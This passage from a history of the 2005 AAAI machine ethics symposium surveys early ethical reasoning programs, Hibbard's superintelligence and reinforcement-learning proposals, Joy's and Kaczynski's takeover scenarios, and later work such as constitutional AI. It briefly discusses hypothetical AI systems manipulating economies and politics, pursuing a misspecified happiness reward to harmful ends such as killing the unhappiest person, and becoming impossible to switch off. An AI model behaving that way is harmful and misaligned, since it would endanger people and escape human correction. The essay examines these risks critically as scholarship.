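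The result is neat, but it rests on only 18 cases. The antibiotic case alone settled nine of them, because the program learned from it to accept every fully autonomous refusal. The correct answers came from a discussion by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from Susan Leigh Anderson's own judgement. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can find a short rule behind a consistent set of opinions, but it cannot show that the opinions are right. The user also has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous. The program asks questions to help, but this may be the hardest question of all. The Andersons hoped that where ethicists disagree, the method would at least reveal exactly what they disagree about.

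Bruce McLaren had also built and tested two programs, which analyze ethical cases but don't decide them. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons for and against that apply to both, that are stronger in one, or that are present in only one. SIROCCO works on engineering ethics. Given a new case, it searches a database of solved cases for the precedents and principles most likely to be relevant, so that a person can build an argument from them. It retrieved relevant material but did less well than an ethics review board given the same task. McLaren thought that ethical problems were too ill-defined for a program to decide. That is perhaps too pessimistic for a narrow dilemma like the one in MedEthEx, but his programs could be useful even to people who disagree about the answer. He planned to turn one of the programs into a tutor for ethics students.

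Marcello Guarini's program was a neural network that gave verdicts but no reasons. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic. Guarini wanted to know whether such a network could support particularism by judging cases without principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained it on 22 short cases. In two of them Jack kills Jill, which counts as permissible in the case where innocent lives are saved but not in the one where he makes a lot of money. The network then did fairly well at classifying another 38 cases.

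But unless the training set showed Jack and Jill doing the same things to each other, the network might judge men and women differently. A person would say that the killer's sex makes no difference, but that is a moral principle, and the designer had to build it into the choice of cases. Guarini concluded that particularism had some merit but gave too small a role to principles. People need them to pick out the differences that matter between similar cases and to revise what they first learned. A machine that could not revise what it first learned would be safe only if its designer had made no mistakes.

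Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki departed furthest from the philosophers' approaches. Their paper, *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005), argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as they speak without studying grammar. Their robot would learn from the Japanese web what people usually do, what tends to follow and how people feel about it. To measure feeling, the system counts how often words of liking and disliking appear near a phrase, with "loved" and "hated" counting 1.3 times as much as "liked" and "disliked". As printed, the formula divides dislikes by likes, which would give the most hated things the highest score for "Positiveness"; presumably they meant to divide likes by dislikes. If "warm beer" appeared with "liked" 200 times, "loved" 50, "disliked" 300 and "hated" 100 (invented counts), the corrected score would be (200 + 65) / (300 + 130), or about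 0.6, meaning that people dislike warm beer more than they like it.

A second measure, "Usualness", treats word combinations that never occur on the web as abnormal. The researchers hoped that this would make the robot ignore strange ideas. They found about 41 times as much online about what to do with a cut finger as about what to do when ruling the world. Parts of the system existed, but the researchers had not yet run the main test, in which a simulated robot in a virtual flat would have to deal with fires and intruders while its owner was out. They expected the robot to call the emergency services.

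They admitted that the majority might not always be right, but thought its mistakes were usually harmless, giving the example that few people know the latest measurement of Mount Everest. This is a poor example, because nobody's rights depend on that error of fact. They came closer to the real problem when they asked what would happen if the robot did what most people do when they meet an intruder, which might be to get scared and do nothing. What is usual and what is right can differ, and a count of web pages measures neither very well, since people write most about what they find interesting. They later built a program that acts on common opinion only when more than two thirds of people agree. That filters out disputed questions, but the program can still act on a mistaken view that most people share, as most people in many societies have been mistaken about slavery.

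## What the programme left out, and the research community that followed

The symposium's reviewers rejected Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which was about machines much more intelligent than people. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought of ethics as a social contract that lets self-interested people cooperate. He argued that the contract had gradually moved towards equality because people are roughly equal in intelligence and have social feelings such as sympathy and guilt. A superintelligent machine would end that rough equality of intelligence. A person can know only about 200 others well, but such a machine might know everybody in the world, which would give it great power to manipulate economies and politics. In Hibbard's view, people could still choose the machine's motives, although they had to accept the ones evolution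 gave them.

Hibbard wanted to set those motives through reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial to repeat actions that bring a reward. The machine needs a model of the world to work out which of its actions led to the reward. It also needs a discount rate, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Hibbard's reward was human happiness, and he wanted a discount rate that would stop the machine from pleasing people now in ways that would make them unhappy later. Suppose a treat gives a man 10 points of happiness today but takes away 2 points a day for the next ten days. If each day's delay halves the value of a point, the later loss counts as about 2 points, so the machine gives him the treat. If each day's delay reduces the value by 1%, the loss counts as 18.9 points, so the machine withholds the treat.

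Critics had objected online that a machine like this might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than people at recognising happy humans. But a machine that can tell dolls from people still has no reason to prefer people if its reward responds to both.

To share happiness fairly, Hibbard borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls and had the machine help the least happy people first. He saw that it might then kill someone who was inconsolably unhappy, since that would remove the lowest score. He therefore suggested that people keep counting after death, at the lowest possible score. The two rules conflict, because after the first death nothing the machine does can raise the lowest score. A machine guided only by that score would then have no basis for choosing between actions.

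Hibbard thought politics would have to settle such questions in the end. His main proposal was a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, backed by treaties and public research money. He opposed the ban that computer scientist Bill Joy had called for in *Wired* in 2000, because he expected the technology to become easier to develop in secret and thought regulated machines could help find illegal ones.

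Hibbard's most practical example was the US pension system. Its trustees expected productivity growth to fall from 2.8% a year to 1.6% by 2013 and the fund to run out by 2041, and one suggested remedy was to raise the retirement age. If machines took over every job, productivity would rise sharply instead, and Hibbard cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion to gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

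### Hibbard's two complaints

Hibbard also read the proceedings. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained of two omissions. The first was reinforcement learning. He warned that an intelligent machine has to learn its own model of the world, and that this model could override ethical rules written in logic.

Hibbard was wrong to say that every paper on implementation except Guarini's used logic. Jeremy used arithmetic, Rzepka and Araki counted words on the web, and Cloos's Utilibot planned with a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. Cloos wrote Utilibot's reward scale by hand. Hibbard also wanted people to decide what the machine should value, but he wanted the machine to keep learning from experience how to recognise happiness and what causes it. None of the systems in the proceedings seems to have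 learned in this way, so his complaint was partly right.

The second omission Hibbard identified was the effect of intelligent machines on society, above all the prospect of nearly 100% unemployment. No title on AAAI's contents page mentions jobs, wealth or weapons, which supports his criticism. The organisers could fairly have replied that unemployment was outside their subject, because a robot can treat everyone it meets well and still have taken somebody's job. But Hibbard's main question, what a superintelligent machine should value, falls within the preface's definition of machine ethics.

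Hibbard was hardly a neutral judge, since his own paper had been rejected, but he did name one exception, Selmer Bringsjord's "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us". Bringsjord gave the symposium's keynote talk on an early version of the paper, and later thanked Torrance, Moor and Michael Anderson for their comments after the talk. Hibbard objected that Bringsjord raised the issues only to rebut Joy.

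Joy had quoted an argument by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, about a world in which machines do everything better than people. One possibility is that people let the machines make more of their decisions, until people depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The other is that a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else. Bringsjord considered the argument fallacious and thought Joy had given no good reason to expect a dark future. He said people should fear what some people might do with robots, not the robots themselves, which is close to Kaczynski's second possibility.

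Bringsjord also doubted that human minds are computers. In a footnote to the published version, he argued that if they were, the world's best engineers should have built one within fifty years of starting in 1950, yet no machine could converse like a sharp toddler. Machines now converse far better than that, so that evidence no longer holds, although he said his case against Joy didn't depend on it.

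The idea of superintelligence was already known in these circles. According to *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had taken part in the Baden-Baden workshops. Hibbard's reference list includes Bostrom's essay on the ethics of advanced AI, from the workshop volume *Cognitive, emotive and ethical aspects of decision making in humans* (2003), edited by Smit, Wallach and George Baker.

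The Andersons left such subjects out of their own research, hoping to win over sceptics. In his 2021 conversation with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson still called it an open question whether superintelligence would become real. But he added that if it did, and people had given little thought to how it should treat them, they would probably have little say in the matter, which is a good argument for having discussed it in 2005.

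Allen and colleagues were more dismissive in 2006, writing that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people and that they themselves were "not futurists". They preferred examples from existing technology. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the purchase was refused because the company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious. They asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone they loved a life-saving operation.

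### Who went on publishing

In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics. It contained eight articles by 14 people, all of whom had papers in the 2005 proceedings. In one article, Allen and colleagues called machine ethics an emerging field and cited four projects from the symposium as the most recent attempts to build it.

In 2007 the Andersons published a report on the symposium in *Minds and Machines*, a journal read by philosophers, with some support from the US National Science Foundation. They also wrote an article for AI researchers in *AI Magazine*, where they began their case for machine ethics with the ethical consequences of what machines already did.

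The Cambridge volume *Machine Ethics* followed in 2011. In its introduction, Anderson and Anderson name 34 contributors, of whom 13 had written for the 2005 proceedings. The overlap may be slightly larger, because they don't name Bringsjord's coauthors and it is hard to trace who wrote three of the 2005 papers. The newcomers included Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Gips also contributed, twenty years after his survey of ethical theories for robots.

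Of the 22 known authors from 2005, 11 appear in both the special issue and the book, and another five appear in one of them. The other six, Cloos, Rzepka, Araki, Duffy, Joue and Pană, appear in neither. The people behind two of the systems Hibbard overlooked are missing from both, perhaps because they had nothing to submit.

These numbers show that a group of people kept working on the subject, but the Andersons edited both publications, so the numbers partly reflect whom they knew and invited. There is also some evidence outside these publications, in the journal *AI & Society*. Its special issue *Ethics and artificial agents* (2008) included a paper by Wallach, Allen and Smit with the same title as their symposium paper, and the same volume contained Susan Leigh Anderson's paper on Asimov and Bringsjord's reply to Joy.

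### Rival starting points

Marija Slavkovik, an AI researcher at the University of Bergen, gave the symposium the most credit, writing in AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) that much of the work in machine ethics can be traced back to the discussions there. She had not attended, and she didn't say which work she meant. Her remark is good evidence of the meeting's reputation among later researchers, but weaker evidence of its influence.

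The Andersons' publications point to an earlier date. The timeline printed with their Scientific American article lists the cochairs' 2004 workshop paper but not the symposium. The timeline is not entirely reliable, since it credits J. Storrs Hall with introducing the phrase "machine ethics" in 2000, thirteen years after Waldrop used it. The philosophers who interviewed the Andersons in 2021 also counted from the 2004 paper. Allen and colleagues went back further, to Peter Danielson's attempts to develop virtuous robots for virtual games, and said that many researchers had tried to give AI ethical capacities since then.

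Work on the subject had begun before the symposium. The best evidence is Wallach's article *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), which he submitted in May 2005, six months before the symposium. He described engineers and scholars who were already writing articles, taking part in workshops and starting a few experiments. The subject had several names, including machine morality and artificial morality, and the symposium did not settle on one at once. In 2007 Moor still declined to commit to any of them.

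According to the biographical note in Scientific American, the Andersons helped to organise "the first international symposium on machine ethics". The meeting was international, with authors from Japan and Romania among others, but AISB, a British society for AI research, had already held a symposium on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights" in Birmingham in 2000. At that symposium Bryson (2000), in *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, suggested a professional body for people who build artificial people, to maintain ethical standards for their products and their dealings with consumers. One of her concerns was that companies might exploit people's empathy by pretending that a robot needed love. The reminder robot that complained "You don't love me anymore" is an example of the kind of product that concerned her.

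Joanna Bryson's proposal was about the builders' conduct, so the 2005 organisers could have classed it as computer ethics. The Baden-Baden workshops are harder to set aside because they were also international and began three years before the symposium. The claim that the symposium was the first is true only among symposia devoted to machine ethics under that name. *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work* makes the safer claim that it was the first AAAI symposium on the subject.

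### How the programme has fared

Fifteen years later, the field was still small. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched eight databases and related work for systems that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and had been built or described in enough detail to build. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines. The organisers' vocabulary had lasted better than some of the alternatives. The survey uses the name "machine ethics" and defines it in nearly the same words as the 2005 preface.

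The survey also includes an objection to the Andersons' rule that machines should not act alone where ethicists disagree. Doing nothing is also a choice with moral consequences, and keeping self-driving cars off the road until everybody agrees could mean accepting accidents the cars would have prevented.

By 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson had reached a similar view about cars. She had long opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but she now thought driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. To win public acceptance, she was willing to let the majority in a society decide what the cars should do when a death might be unavoidable. She said this was consistent with her earlier position because people would still make the rules. But a car that follows rules its designers chose is not an explicit ethical agent, which she had called the goal of the field.

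Slavkovik described AI ethics as a larger discipline that had developed since 2005 and that, according to some people, now includes machine ethics. Much of it concerns human oversight of AI. Bryson, who opened the 2021 meeting Slavkovik was reporting on, argued that words such as "trust" and "responsibility" properly apply only to people. Someone who trusts the date on a milk carton is trusting the people who certify and check the milk. On this view, making a machine ethical does not remove the need to hold its makers responsible.

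Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, challenged the organisers' methods more directly. Michael Anderson thought it had little to offer ethics because it needs far more data than is available in ethics. He also thought that nobody could guarantee ethical behaviour from a system trained on unchecked data in ways people can't inspect, and that people were unlikely to accept such systems without a guarantee. He was wrong about acceptance, since people now widely use language models without one. The shortage of data also looks less serious than he supposed, because these models learn from huge amounts of text in which people argue about right and wrong. But he was right that the data is mostly unchecked, and a model can learn bad moral views from it as well as good ones.

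Other researchers have continued with logic. Stefania Costantini's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (2024) accepts that checking a machine before its release is not enough if it goes on learning afterwards, which was much of Hibbard's worry. Costantini proposes having the machine check itself as it runs. The designer writes a condition that must hold over some period, and a remedy for the machine to apply if it doesn't. For example, a hospital robot might have to keep a drug below a certain dose until a doctor has seen the patient, and call a nurse if the dose goes over. Costantini also describes the "restraining bolt" method, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, as very promising. It makes reinforcement learning itself obey rules written in logic.

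Some developers of language models also combine written principles with reinforcement learning, though without the logic. In constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles in ordinary English, and is then trained on the revised answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning. People can read the principles, as Susan Leigh Anderson wanted, but they can't prove that the trained model will follow them.
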